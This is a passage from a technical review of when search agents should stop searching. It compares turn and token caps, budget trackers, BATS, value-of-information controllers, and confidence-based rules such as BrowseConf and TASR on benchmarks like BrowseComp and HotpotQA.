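Self-RAG's very low exact-match scores are probably due largely to its tendency to answer in full sentences, which exact match counts as wrong. On TriviaQA, the larger version scored 6.4% here, but 69.3% in Asai and colleagues' own test, which only required the output to contain the answer. Self-RAG also ran on its original Llama 2 model, while the other methods used the newer Llama 3.1 8B.

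A separate test of the triggers alone, on 1,100 questions, is more informative about Self-RAG. It measured how often each system would have searched when its answer from memory was wrong. The rate was 48% for Self-RAG's retrieve token, 60% for FLARE, and 88% for a second trained model that marks doubtful points while it reasons. When Self-RAG chose not to search, it was right only 25% of the time.

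FLARE searched on almost every question, so searching too rarely can't explain its result in the table. Because it still scored below the system that always searched, the problem must lie in its queries or in how it used the results. DRAGIN did better than FLARE in both comparisons, as it had in its own paper.

Better decisions about when to search can't fully explain the trained model's lead over FLARE and DRAGIN, although the paper attributes the lead to them. On Natural Questions, which consists of real Google queries, never searching scored 29.2% and always searching scored 25.4%. The trained model scored 52.4% while searching on a quarter of the questions. If training had changed only the decision to search, more than nine in ten of those searches would have had to turn a wrong answer into a right one.

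Part of the gap may come from the scoring or the prompt. In the paper's calibration tests, which involved no retrieval, the untrained model got 46.5% of Natural Questions right and the trained one 48.2%. Isolating the trigger would also require running the trained model with search always off and with search always on, which the comparison doesn't include.

### Long searches and failing sources

These comparisons cover far shorter searches than those on BrowseComp-Plus. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* allows one search per question and leaves multi-turn agents to future research. In Moskvoretskii and colleagues' tests, neither FLARE nor DRAGIN averaged more than about four searches on any dataset. Neither comparison used an agent that writes its own queries through tool calls, reads the results and plans the next step.

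They also didn't test sources that fail repeatedly. In the closest experiment, Yan and colleagues randomly removed some of the accurate search results on PopQA. Self-RAG's accuracy fell, but more slowly when they added Corrective RAG. But the web search still worked, so the system always had a good second source.

A trigger based on trained confidence might keep starting searches if every source failed, because a well-calibrated model would still report low confidence after each useless one. Checking the results for relevance would help only if the verdict changed what the agent did next, since an agent can judge its results useless and still keep searching.

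## Fixed turn and token budgets, and agents that are told their budget

A harness can also stop a search when a count reaches a limit, which most agent frameworks let developers set. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists several of these settings: LangChain and CrewAI limit iterations, LangGraph limits recursion, and OpenAI's Agents SDK limits turns.

Default limits are often low for hard questions. Open Deep Research, an open-source agent from Hugging Face, allows 20 turns (Yen, Lee and colleagues, *Lost in the Maze*, 2025). Perplexity's search_evals, a framework for testing search agents, allows 10 search calls per question (Lee, Yoon and colleagues, *K-BROWSECOMP*, 2026).

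Turn limits can also multiply when one agent calls another. Open Deep Research has a manager agent that can take 20 turns and a search agent that can take 20 turns each time the manager delegates to it. If the manager delegated on every turn, the search agent could take 400 turns in total.

When a run reaches its limit, the harness can do one of three things:

- **Raise an error.** OpenAI's Agents SDK raises one called MaxTurnsExceeded. Unless the developer's program handles it, the user gets no answer.
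- **Return nothing.** Tongyi-DeepResearch's unfinished runs on BrowseComp-Plus ended this way.
- **Force an answer.** In Yen and colleagues' version of ReAct, the harness calls the model one last time and accepts only a final answer.

Whether a forced answer is better than none depends on the penalty for a wrong one.

A turn limit controls cost only loosely, because the model rereads a growing record on every turn. If each turn adds 5,000 tokens, the model reads 275,000 tokens over 10 turns and 1,050,000 over 20. Doubling the limit almost quadruples the reading, though not necessarily the cost, since providers charge less for text they have recently processed. A time limit has a different problem, which is that changing the deadline may change the agent's answer.

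### Loops that no limit covers

A limit works only if it covers the part of the program that repeats. Hou and colleagues built a checker that scans an agent's code, without running it, for cycles that could call a model or tool indefinitely. It flagged 74 possible cases in 6,549 GitHub projects. The researchers then read the code and confirmed 68 of them, across 47 projects.

The open-source project Bisheng sets no round or time limit on the search loop in its code for connecting to models from the Chinese company Moonshot. The program calls the model and checks why its reply ended. If the reply ended with a request for a web search, the program adds the request and a tool message to the history and calls the model again, so each call sends a longer history than the last. The loop ends only when a reply contains no tool request.

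A limit can also be in the wrong place. Suppose a harness allows an agent ten turns, but an outer program restarts the agent until an evaluator accepts its answer. The limit applies to each attempt, but the number of attempts is unlimited.

The 47 projects are less than 1% of the total, but the tool may have missed others. The tool also can't detect an agent that makes no progress within a valid limit. Because Hou and colleagues examined code rather than live runs, their count doesn't show how often these loops run out of control.

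### The context window as an unplanned budget

Every model has a context window, the maximum amount of text it can process at once. An agent that fills this window has to stop or discard something, even if it has turns left. Yen and colleagues found that filling the window was the main cause of failure for their ReAct agent on BrowseComp. Each search returned ten results with up to 10,000 characters from each page, so a single search could add 100,000 characters. Even with a limit of ten turns, the agent overflowed the window on most questions.

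When that happened, the harness prompted the model to answer without tools and without the evidence it had gathered. With OpenAI's o3, the ReAct agent got only 7% of questions right.

Other agents failed for different reasons. Search-o1, which summarises search results before adding them to the context, mostly ran out of tool calls. Open Deep Research often stopped too early, and in 10% of its runs it didn't use any tools. A larger turn limit might help Search-o1, but it would do little for an agent whose context window is full or one that stops before reaching the limit.

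Yen and colleagues designed their own harness, SLIM, to fill the context window more slowly. A search returns only titles, URLs and short snippets. The agent chooses which pages to open and receives only the section of each page that best matches what it is looking for. Every 50 turns, the model replaces the whole history with a summary.

Using o3, SLIM scored 56% with a 150-turn limit, compared with 48% for Search-o1 with a 50-turn limit. The two settings cost about the same, so a turn limit is a poor guide to cost unless the harness is also specified.

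SLIM also abstained on 28% of questions, compared with 4% for Search-o1. Yen and colleagues count abstention as a failure because the agent could have searched further. But when SLIM gave a wrong answer, 19% of the claims in its explanation had no support in its search results, compared with 47% for Search-o1. Users who would rather have no answer than an unsupported one might therefore prefer SLIM.

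### Why a larger call budget stopped helping

If agents fail because they run out of searches, a higher limit should help. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, running Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro on BrowseComp. They limited search queries and page visits separately, with the same limit for each. The table gives averages per question, and the last two rows show the methods they developed in response.

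| Agent | Limit per tool | Accuracy | Searches | Pages opened | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 10 | 10.3% | 7.9 | 0.6 | $0.05 |
| ReAct | 30 | 10.5% | 13.8 | 1.3 | $0.08 |
| ReAct | 100 | 12.6% | 14.2 | 1.4 | $0.10 |
| ReAct with Budget Tracker | 10 | 12.8% | 8.5 | 1.1 | $0.07 |
| BATS | 100 | 24.6% | 87.3 | 13.6 | $1.10 |

Raising the limit from 30 to 100 added less than half a search per question on average, and fewer than 1% of runs reached a limit of 50. The limit had little effect because the agent usually stopped earlier, either because it rated its answer good enough or because it was stuck.

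Gemini 2.5 Flash, a smaller model, searched more but gained little from it. It reached a limit of 30 in 43% of its runs. Raising the limit to 100 reduced this to 3% and increased the average number of searches from 23 to 30, but accuracy rose only from 9% to 10%. The lower limit therefore saved about a quarter of the searches but lost about a tenth of the correct answers.

These results are for models from 2025. GPT-5.5 reportedly scores 84.4% on BrowseComp, so current agents may make much better use of extra searches.

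### Showing the agent its budget

An agent can't plan around a limit that it doesn't know about. Budget Tracker, Liu and colleagues' simplest method, adds a line after every tool result with the number of queries and pages used and remaining. It also gives the agent instructions at the start, which depend on the share of the budget left:

| Budget left | Searches | Pages | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
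| At least 70% | 3 to 5 varied queries at once | Up to 2 or 3 | Explore broadly |
| 30% to 70% | 2 or 3 refined queries | 1 or 2 | Fill the main gaps |
| 10% to 30% | 1 focused query | At most 1 | Check one fact or finish |
| Below 10% | 1 query or page at most, only if essential | (shared with searches) | Answer, or write "None" if still unsure |

With a limit of ten, one batch of four queries moves the agent out of the top band, while with a limit of 100 it can make 30 queries before the advice changes. The ReAct agent averaged 14, so a typical run would stay in the top band throughout. The advice also doesn't depend on what the agent has found, so an agent one query away from the answer gets the same advice as one that has found nothing useful.

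With a limit of 100, the tracker raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 12.6% to 14.6%. Liu and colleagues tested three models on three sets of questions, and accuracy rose in all nine cases, by 1.0 to 2.6 points. Several of these gains are no larger than the variation between repeated runs, but it is unlikely that all nine would be positive by chance. The comparison doesn't show how much of the benefit came from the counter and how much from the advice.

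Liu and colleagues emphasise that the tracker with a limit of 10 matched the accuracy of ReAct with a limit of 100 and cost 31% less. But compared with ReAct at the same limit of 10, the tracker raised both accuracy and cost, partly because the agent opened almost twice as many pages.

The tracker helped much more with coding, where the limit affected most runs. With 50 tool calls allowed, Gemini 3 Flash solved 55% of software problems with the tracker and 37% without it, using about 46 calls either way. A coding agent that runs out of calls before finishing its fix probably gets no credit, so it has more to gain from knowing when to finish.

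### How BATS plans and checks within a budget

BATS, short for Budget-Aware Test-time Scaling, adds a planner and a verifier to the tracker. The planner sorts the clues in a question into broad ones, which can produce candidates, and narrow ones, which can confirm or rule out a candidate. The agent starts with the broad clues. It keeps a branching checklist that records how many queries and pages each step used and whether the step is pending, done, failed or partly done. Failed steps stay on the list so the agent doesn't repeat them. As the budget shrinks, the agent is supposed to open fewer new branches and check fewer details.

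When the agent proposes an answer, the verifier labels each clue as satisfied, contradicted or impossible to verify. It then makes one of three decisions:

- **Success:** the answer satisfies every clue.
- **Continue:** a few clues remain unverified, but the approach is promising and there is enough budget to fix the problem.
- **Pivot:** the approach has failed, searches for some fact keep failing, or too little budget remains to complete the current plan.

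After a pivot, the model summarises what it learned and starts again with the remaining budget. Restarting makes sense when the approach has failed, but is questionable when the budget is nearly gone, because a new plan may need more searches than the old one. The verifier can also repeat the agent's mistakes, for example by interpreting the clues to fit a wrong answer.

By default, BATS keeps making new attempts after it has verified an answer, until one of its budgets runs out. A model then chooses among the verified answers. If there are none, BATS returns the last answer proposed. It therefore uses up a budget even when the question has no answer, and its verifier works on the assumption that there is one.

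Stopping at the first verified answer reduced accuracy on BrowseComp from 24.6% to 18.7%. The early-stopping version scored 15.4% without the verifier and 17.0% without the planner. Some verified answers must have been wrong, since further attempts improved the result.

Liu and colleagues also varied the limit for early-stopping BATS on BrowseComp-ZH, a set of 289 questions about the Chinese web. Accuracy rose from 29.8% with a limit of 3 to 37.4% with a limit of 200. ReAct never exceeded 30.7%, which BATS passed with a limit of 5. A separate test with a limit of 100 gave 39.1%, so the highest limits may add nothing.

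### What the agents cost

To compare agents that use tools and tokens differently, Liu and colleagues convert both to money:

cost = price of all tokens + number of tool calls × $0.001

They price input, output and cached tokens separately, at the model provider's rates. Each query and each opened page counts as one tool call.

With a limit of 100 tool calls, ReAct averaged 15.6 calls per question. Those calls cost 1.6 cents out of a total of 9.9 cents, and tokens accounted for the other 84%. A limit on tool calls therefore controls most of the cost only indirectly, by reducing how much the model reads and writes.

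BATS roughly doubled ReAct's accuracy but cost about 11 times as much. A majority vote over several ReAct runs is a fairer comparison because it can also use a large budget. On BrowseComp-ZH, BATS with early stopping reached 37% accuracy for about $0.23 per question, while the majority vote cost more than $0.50 per question to match it.

### Scoring the next action

With Budget Tracker, the model chooses how to use its remaining budget. *Inference-Time Budget Control for LLM Search Agents* (Fang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) moves that choice to the harness. Before each step, a controller scores three actions: searching, splitting the question into smaller ones, and answering.

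utility = estimated progress + signals from the run − budget penalty

score = utility / cost, or zero if the utility is negative

A critic estimates progress from signals such as unresolved links between facts, repeated steps and the risk of answering too soon. A penalty makes searching and splitting less attractive when little budget remains. After scoring, fixed rules can block an action, for example to prevent an early answer to a multi-hop question.

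Suppose an agent has made one search on a two-hop question and has one call left. In this invented example, searching again has an estimated progress of 0.5, signals worth 0.2 and a penalty of 0.3, so its utility is 0.4. Its cost is 1, so its score is also 0.4. Answering has a utility of only 0.2, but its cost is 0.4, so its score is 0.5. The controller would answer unless a rule blocked it. Dividing utility by cost favours low-cost actions, which may be why such rules are necessary.

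Fang and colleagues call this score the value of information, but it is looser than the calculation for an ideal searcher. They set the weights by hand, and none of the signals they list directly estimates whether the source contains the answer.

The budgets ranged from one tool call and 100 output tokens to three calls and 500 tokens, and any run that exceeded either limit counted as a failure. With Qwen3-32B, the controller had the highest F1 in 7 of 16 combinations of dataset and budget and tied for the highest in 2 more. It beat BATS in 10 of the 16. Its advantage was largest at the lower budgets, where one wasted search could use up the whole budget.

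The budget penalty mattered most. With a budget of two calls and 300 tokens, average F1 across four datasets was 0.52 for the full controller and 0.38 without the penalty. BAVT, the search method that the controller builds on, scored 0.41. Some of the gain may come from staying within the limits rather than from searching better, because exceeding a limit counted as a failure. The size of the controller's lead over BAVT is also uncertain. It was 15% to 40% in this comparison, depending on the dataset, but 6% to 18% in another by Fang and colleagues.

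A larger budget didn't always help. On Bamboogle, a set of two-hop questions, F1 was 0.60 with two calls and 300 tokens but 0.56 with three calls and 500 tokens. Agents on BrowseComp may need dozens of searches, so we can't tell from these results whether the controller would work there.

### Stopping too late and too early

In *KARL* (2026), Databricks used reinforcement learning to train GLM 4.5 Air, an open model, to search. The trained agent, also called KARL, and the original model could each take up to 200 steps, but they behaved differently.

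One question had five conditions. The original model tried to verify all of them and used all 200 steps without answering. KARL gave an answer that met most of the conditions, after 57 steps on one attempt and 7 on another. The original model needed a rule for accepting incomplete evidence. A lower step limit would have saved steps but still produced no answer unless the harness forced one.

KARL made the opposite mistake on a question that required arithmetic with sports statistics. It stopped after 13 queries and gave no answer, although the documents it had retrieved contained the necessary numbers. It had kept looking for a page that gave the total instead of calculating it, so more searches were unlikely to help.

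On a third question, KARL found the answer at step 155, so a lower limit of 100 steps would have stopped it too early. Claude Sonnet 4.5 stopped after 25 steps and concluded that the information was unavailable, while the original GLM model used all 200 steps without finding the answer.

Training nevertheless removed many unnecessary searches. On 87 questions for which every version of the agent retrieved all the gold documents, the average number of searches fell from 91 to 32, while accuracy rose from 53% to 71%. Both before and after training, the agent made most of its searches when it already had everything it needed. But KARL also gave up early more often than the original model, perhaps because it had learned to associate short searches with correct answers.

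### Ten searches or twenty

Lee and colleagues tested whether a limit of ten searches was lowering agents' scores on K-BrowseComp, a set of difficult questions about Korea. They doubled the limit for two models on the same 100 questions. The score of Google's Gemma 4 31B fell from 29% to 28%, and that of K-EXAONE, a Korean model, rose from 12% to 16%. These differences of one and four questions could easily be due to chance.

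The two models may also have been poor choices for the test. On the main set of 300 questions, Gemma averaged 8.1 searches when it was wrong, so many of its failures probably didn't reach the limit. K-EXAONE averaged 9.5, so it had more to gain from a higher limit. DeepSeek V4 Pro averaged 9.8, so most of its failed runs reached or nearly reached the limit, but Lee and colleagues didn't test it with a limit of 20.

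They also didn't test GPT-5.5 with the higher limit. It got 46% of the main set right and averaged 9.2 searches when it was wrong. Since it averaged more than ten searches on BrowseComp-Plus, the limit may have kept it from answering some questions correctly here.

A.X-4.0, another Korean model, had the opposite problem. It averaged only 1.4 searches when it was wrong and 2.4 when it was right. Raising its limit would do nothing, since it rarely used even a quarter of the existing limit.

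### What a cap can't see

A cap on the whole run guarantees that the agent will stop, however badly it judges its own progress. No method that relies on the agent's judgement can guarantee this, so even a harness with a better stopping rule needs a cap as a backstop. As the main stopping rule, though, a cap stops an agent that is about to find the answer at the same point as one that has no chance of finding it. The estimate that 20 searches would preserve about nine in ten correct answers on BrowseComp-Plus is encouraging, but every question in that benchmark has an answer in the collection.

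The worked example from the start, in which each search deducts 0.10 points, gives a rough idea of how much this blindness lowers the score. Suppose half of the questions go to a source with an 80% chance of holding the answer, and half to a source with a 50% chance. The best single cap is three searches, which gives an average score of 0.35. A cap of eight gives only 0.25.

An agent that knew which source it was using could stop after five searches with the better one and two with the other, but this would raise the average score only slightly, to 0.37. An agent that knew whether the source contained the answer could search until it found it or skip the search, and would score 0.54. Tuning the cap for each source therefore recovers less than a tenth of what the agent loses by not knowing whether the answer is there. No real agent can know this for certain, but its confidence and the documents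 it has retrieved may give some indication.

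## BrowseConf and TASR: stopping on confidence

A model's confidence in its answer takes little compute to obtain and, unlike a fixed cap, can vary between questions. FLARE and DRAGIN use the model's confidence in individual words to decide when to search. BrowseConf and TASR use its confidence in a complete answer to decide whether to do more work.

### How BrowseConf starts a new attempt

*BrowseConf* (Ou, Li and colleagues, 2025) lets an agent search until it answers, which can take more than 70 turns, and prompts it to rate its confidence in the answer from 0 to 100. If the rating reaches a threshold, the harness returns the answer. Otherwise the agent tries the question again, for up to ten attempts in total. If no attempt reaches the threshold, the harness returns the answer with the highest confidence.

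To set the threshold, Ou and colleagues ran each agent once on 500 questions from a separate dataset. They chose the lowest confidence τ that satisfied

(accuracy at confidence τ or above − overall accuracy) / overall accuracy ≥ k/100

If overall accuracy is 30% and k is 20, at least 36% of the answers at or above the threshold must be right. A threshold of 95 therefore means only that the accepted answers are more accurate than average by at least the chosen margin, not that 95% of them are right.

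BrowseConf has three versions, which differ in what the next attempt receives:

- **Zero** starts from scratch.
- **Summary** passes on the evidence found so far, promising pages that the agent hasn't opened, and an account of what it tried.
- **Neg** lists the earlier answers as incorrect and tells the agent not to repeat them unless one turns out to be right.

In one run of the Neg version, the agent had to name the architect of a brutalist building. The first two attempts took about 60 steps each and produced wrong names, with confidences of 92 and 85. The third took seven steps and found the right architect, Raffaele Contigiani, with a confidence of 97. The rule worked here because it counted a confidence of 92 as too low to stop.

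Notes can also raise the agent's confidence without adding much evidence. In a run of the Summary version, the agent gave the right answer with a confidence of 92, read a summary of its own work, and gave the same answer with a confidence of 97. Ou and colleagues warn that a summary can make the agent overconfident in a wrong answer too.

### Accuracy by confidence, and the number of attempts

On BrowseComp, both gpt-oss-120b and DeepSeek-V3.1 were almost never right when they stated a confidence below 70. Between 90 and 94, DeepSeek-V3.1 was right 53% of the time and gpt-oss-120b less often. Above 95, each model's accuracy was more than double its overall average (34% for gpt-oss-120b and 30% for DeepSeek-V3.1). The confidence scores are far too high as probabilities, but they rank the answers well enough to identify which ones need another attempt.

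The table compares BrowseConf with votes over ten attempts on BrowseComp. The weighted vote gives more weight to answers with higher stated confidence.

| Method | gpt-oss-120b accuracy | Attempts | DeepSeek-V3.1 accuracy | Attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 33.8% | 1 | 29.5% | 1 |
| Majority vote | 47.5% | 10 | 36.7% | 10 |
| Weighted vote | 52.2% | 10 | 38.7% | 10 |
| BrowseConf-Zero | 52.1% | 3.8 | 41.3% | 5.7 |
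| BrowseConf-Summary | 48.7% | 3.3 | 40.1% | 5.6 |
| BrowseConf-Neg | 54.5% | 3.9 | 41.8% | 5.7 |

BrowseConf-Neg beat both voting methods with about half as many attempts or fewer. Part of its advantage may come from the instruction to find a different answer, but BrowseConf-Zero, which has no such instruction, roughly matched or beat the weighted vote.

That instruction can backfire when a low-confidence answer is right. On the Chinese-language BrowseComp-ZH, DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 54.3% with the Neg version, 59.2% with Zero and 59.9% with either vote. Choosing better among attempts could also raise accuracy a lot, since at least one of gpt-oss-120b's ten attempts was right for 70% of the BrowseComp questions.

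A stricter threshold has diminishing returns. Raising k from 5 to 10 improved gpt-oss-120b's accuracy much more than raising it from 10 to 20, and each increase required more attempts.

### Why BrowseConf waits until the end

BrowseConf checks the agent's confidence only after an attempt ends, to determine whether to start another. An agent that goes wrong on its third search can still make another 60 before that check. The savings in the table come from skipping whole attempts, and the rule does not shorten the first attempt.

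Checking earlier would save more if confidence predicted by then whether a run would end correctly. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Last Step Matters*, tested this by asking five open-weight models for their confidence at every step on three sets of hard questions. They measured how well confidence separated runs that ended correctly from runs that didn't, using the area under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is chance. The area averaged 0.85 for the final confidence but no more than 0.60 halfway through a run, and it was still below 0.70 after 90% of the steps.

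Li and colleagues attribute this to changes of direction. They found phrases such as "let me try a different approach" in 87% of BrowseComp runs, with an average of 8.5 changes per run. Confidence measured halfway through a run, whether low or high, may therefore concern an idea or candidate that the agent later drops.

Suppose a harness restarts any run with a confidence below 90%. If it checks confidence halfway through, it would restart 96% of the runs that were going to fail, but 36% of the runs it restarted would have succeeded. That is barely better than restarting every run, since 38% of all runs succeeded. If it checks at the end, it would restart 76% of the failed runs, and only 12% of the runs it restarted would have had the right answer.

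Li and colleagues also compared BrowseConf-Neg with a method that makes the agent pause and replan whenever its confidence falls below 80%. BrowseConf-Neg took a similar number of steps and was more accurate with both models on all three sets of questions.

### How TASR works

*TASR* (Training-Free Adaptive Stopping Rule; Kieback, Amadasun and colleagues, 2026) does stop within an attempt, but its search is much simpler. The search tool ranks passages once, using the original question. In the first round, the model sees the top passage and gives a short answer. In each later round, it also sees the next passage and answers again, up to five rounds. The agent never writes a new query, so it can't get stuck in a query loop, but it also can't reword the question to recover from a bad ranking.

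The rule stops the search when two conditions hold:

answer in this round = answer in the previous round

estimated probability that the answer is right > 0.25

The estimate comes from the gap between the model's two leading options for the first token of its answer:

gap = ln(probability of the first option) − ln(probability of the second)

If the model gives "The" a probability of 0.60 and "Titus" 0.20, the gap is ln 3, or 1.10. With probabilities of 0.90 and 0.01, the gap is 4.50. The threshold of 0.25 doesn't apply to this raw gap, which would be 0.25 if the first option were only 1.3 times as likely as the second.

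Isotonic calibration uses questions with known answers to convert the gap to a probability. It sorts past answers by their gap and looks at how often they were right, never letting the estimated probability fall as the gap rises. Suppose four equally sized groups, in order of increasing gap, were right 20%, 50%, 40% and 80% of the time. The second and third are in the wrong order, so the method merges them and assigns 45% to both. A new answer then gets the probability for its gap. The method corrects the scale but can't make the gap better at ranking right answers above wrong ones.

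Kieback and colleagues used 100 questions to fit a separate conversion for each round, because the same signal corresponds to a different accuracy as evidence accumulates. In one test, answers with the highest stated confidence were right 44% of the time in the first round and 64% in the fifth.

One of their examples asks for the title of the 1979 film of a Shakespeare play in which the poet who wrote *Whale Nation* had a main role.

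| Round | New passage | Answer | Estimated probability | Same answer as before? | Stop? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Heathcote Williams, the poet | Titus Andronicus | 0.30 | No earlier answer | No |
| 2 | The 1979 film of *The Tempest* | The Tempest | 0.81 | No | No |
| 3 | The next passage in the ranking | The Tempest | 0.80 | Yes | Yes |

A rule that used only the probability would have stopped in the first round with the wrong film. Waiting for a repeated answer prevented this, but it required a third round after the model already had the right answer.

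### How TASR was chosen, and what it saves

Kieback and colleagues tested 381 stopping rules with one model, Qwen 3.6-27B, on HotpotQA. They started with all 255 combinations of eight signals, including a repeated answer, stated confidence, search scores and a judge model's opinion. They then tested 63 more combinations with a prompt that asked for confidence before the answer, and another 63 after adding the gap. In the last group, TASR was the only rule with a statistically significant advantage over always using three rounds.

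Rules that stopped when any one of several signals fired usually stopped too early. Each signal fired in about half of the rounds, and at least one of a pair fired in about three quarters. Stated confidence was nearly useless with the original prompt because the model gave itself 5 out of 5 in 96.5% of rounds. Asking for confidence before the answer produced a wider spread of scores, and the best rule for that prompt used confidence alone, but F1 fell by 5 to 7 points.

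Some of the best rule's success may be luck because it was chosen from 381, so its results elsewhere matter more. The table gives averages for three models on HotpotQA and 2WikiMultihopQA, where each question comes with ten passages, including the two needed to answer it.

| Rule | F1 | Rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Always one round | 35.3 | 1.00 |
| Always three rounds | 54.0 | 3.00 |
| TASR | 57.4 | 3.13 |
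| Always five rounds | 60.5 | 5.00 |
| Stop at the first correct answer, with hindsight | 65.3 | 1.61 |

Most of TASR's lead over a fixed three rounds comes from Gemma-4-31B, whose F1 rose by 8.6 points, compared with 1.5 for Qwen and 0.2 for Mistral's Devstral. Gemma also used more than three rounds. It averaged 4.1 on 2WikiMultihopQA, where it gained about 10 points, so part of that gain came from extra reading.

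With passages from full Wikipedia collections, TASR's lead shrank to 0.7 points, at an average of 2.98 rounds. TASR was significantly better than three fixed rounds in seven of the 32 combinations of model, search method and dataset, and significantly worse in none. Five of those seven used Gemma. TASR therefore seems to be a safe replacement for three fixed rounds, with a clear benefit mainly for a weak and overconfident model.

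Those savings are in model calls, since TASR runs only one search per question. It also needs token probabilities and works with short answers, so it can't be used with many commercial models or for most research reports.

### Search makes agents overconfident

Both rules depend on the model's confidence, which search itself can distort. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) compared a small Qwen model without tools, with a search tool, and after training to use the tool. On HotpotQA questions that all three versions got wrong, average stated confidence rose from 86% without search to 91% with search and 97% after training. Confidence in wrong answers to mathematics problems fell with a tool for running code, which returns a definite result.

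The timing of the confidence question also matters. *DualStake* (Xu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) asked small search agents for their confidence twice, once between the last search and the answer, and again after the answer. The earlier estimate was closer to the agents' actual accuracy. The researchers then trained agents to estimate their confidence more accurately, which cut the average calibration error of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model from 0.52 to 0.18 without reducing accuracy. Calibration error is the average difference between stated confidence and actual accuracy, computed over groups of answers with similar confidence.

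Ignoring partial credit, their training reward is c if the agent is right and −c if it is wrong, where c is its stated confidence. If its chance of being right is π, the expected reward is (2π − 1)c. An agent with a 60% chance of being right therefore does best by raising its stated confidence to 0.9, where the reward stops increasing. This teaches the agent to separate probable successes from probable failures, which a stopping rule can use, but it doesn't reward the agent for reporting its actual chance of being right.

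Better calibration doesn't always improve stopping. Chhikara (2026), in *Evaluating Confidence-Gated Retrieval with Matched Trajectory Replay*, had agents answer once their confidence reached 70% and otherwise retrieve more evidence, up to three times. An agent still below 70% after the third retrieval gave no answer. Every agent saw the same evidence in the same order, and the stopping rule used either its raw confidence or an isotonic correction fitted before any retrieval.

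| Model and questions | Confidence | Answered | Right when it answered | Right overall | Retrievals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B, HotpotQA | Raw | 99.9% | 60.9% | 60.9% | 0.42 |
| Qwen3-235B, HotpotQA | Calibrated | 95.0% | 79.9% | 75.9% | 1.40 |
| Mistral Small 4, MuSiQue | Raw | 99.7% | 15.9% | 15.9% | 0.26 |
| Mistral Small 4, MuSiQue | Calibrated | 7.3% | 45.5% | 3.3% | 2.92 |

In the Mistral case, calibration made the agent use nearly its whole budget and then withhold almost every answer. If it had always retrieved three times and then answered, it would have been right 55% of the time. Chhikara found that calibrated confidence was more accurate than raw confidence after one or two retrievals, but after the third it was less accurate for all three models tested. TASR avoids this mistake by using a separate conversion for each round.

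Chhikara also points out that calibration can't show whether another retrieval would help. FLARE and DRAGIN have the same limitation.

### When the lookup fails

If the search had not returned the page about *The Tempest*, the model might have repeated "Titus Andronicus" in the second round, still with an estimated probability of 0.30, and TASR would have stopped. Neither stopping condition depends on whether the new passage is relevant. An answer from memory, or a guess based on the first passage, can stay the same because the search has found nothing useful.

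Kieback and colleagues found that when repetition was the only condition for stopping, about 3% of runs stopped on a wrong answer before the needed passage appeared. When they also required a probability above 0.25, about half of those runs reached the correct answer in a later round. *The Model Knows When to Stop* (2026), which uses a similar rule for reading long documents, also notes that stability alone can't show whether an answer is correct.

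The 3% probably understates the risk when a source has nothing relevant, because the passages in that test came from sets that always contained the evidence. The conversion from gap to probability was also derived from such sets, so an answer's estimated chance of being right in the second round partly reflects the chance that a useful passage has already arrived. If none can arrive, the estimate is likely too high. Some searches of full Wikipedia must have missed the evidence, but the published scores don't separate those questions from the rest.

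If the model's answers keep changing or its estimated probability stays low, TASR runs all five rounds and returns the last answer. This wastes little, at most five model calls and one search, but the rule has no option to abstain. Even stopping at the threshold means accepting a 75% chance of error. By the formula for abstention, giving such an answer is better than abstaining only if the penalty for an error is less than a third of the reward for a right answer.

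BrowseConf can waste far more steps. If a question has no answer and the agent therefore reports low confidence, the harness runs all ten attempts. At 60 steps each, like the failed attempts in the architect example, that would be 600 steps, though later attempts with notes are often shorter. An attempt that fills the context window counts as a failure and leads to a restart. After the tenth attempt, the harness still returns the answer with the highest confidence. The prompt also instructs the agent to assume every question has an answer and never to say that it can't find one.

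Retries also give the agent more chances to be wrongly confident. Suppose each attempt at an impossible question has a 5% chance of producing a wrong answer with confidence above the threshold. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of ten does so is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The harness would accept that answer as a success and stop.

Ou and colleagues tested only questions with known answers and a working search tool, so their averages of two to six attempts don't show how many attempts BrowseConf would make on impossible questions. A simple safeguard would be to stop and abstain after several low-confidence attempts, but they didn't test one.

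### Checking the answer against the retrieved text

Confidence would be a safer guide if the harness also checked that the answer came from something the agent had found. Kook, So and colleagues (2026) tested such a check in *Beyond Confidence*, but they used it to choose among eight finished attempts, not to decide when to stop.

They first found a flaw in confidence based on token probabilities. Once a document is in the model's context, words copied from it become easy to predict, whether or not they answer the question. In runs of Tongyi-DeepResearch on BrowseComp-Plus, half the attempts took at least 93% of their content words from retrieved documents. On questions that all eight attempts got wrong, the average confidence score was still 87% of its highest level.

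TASR's gap may have the same weakness, since the first word of an answer often comes from a passage. Calibration can lower inflated values on average, but it can't distinguish a correct copied name from a wrong one with the same gap.

Kook and colleagues' alternative weights each attempt by word overlap:

weight = largest share of the answer's words found in any one retrieved document

"Answer" here means the agent's full written report, including its reasons and evidence. A weighted vote across the attempts then selects the answer with the largest total weight. On BrowseComp-Plus, Tongyi-DeepResearch scored 62.0% with a simple majority vote, 65.7% with votes weighted by token probabilities, 68.0% with votes weighted by stated confidence and 71.1% with votes weighted by word overlap.

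Overlap's advantage over stated confidence was less consistent elsewhere. Across 20 combinations of model and benchmark, overlap was better in 13, stated confidence was better in 4, and they tied in 3. Overlap's average lead was 1.5 points, or about two questions in a typical 150-question test. Combining the two beat overlap alone in nine cases, but Kook and colleagues chose the mix that worked best on the same questions, which inflates the result.

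Overlap can expose an unsupported guess, as it did for a question about which royal family a person's spouse came from. Two attempts found a page about the Nwoko family and answered correctly, with weights of 0.18 and 0.12. The other attempts named famous European royal families without finding relevant evidence, and their weights were 0.07 or lower. Confidence based on token probabilities was almost the same for all the attempts.

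However, overlap doesn't show that the evidence supports the conclusion. When at least one attempt was right, the weighted vote still chose a wrong answer on 26 of 616 questions. In 24 of those cases, a wrong attempt had found documents on the right topic but drawn the wrong conclusion. Deciding whether the evidence is complete requires a different test.

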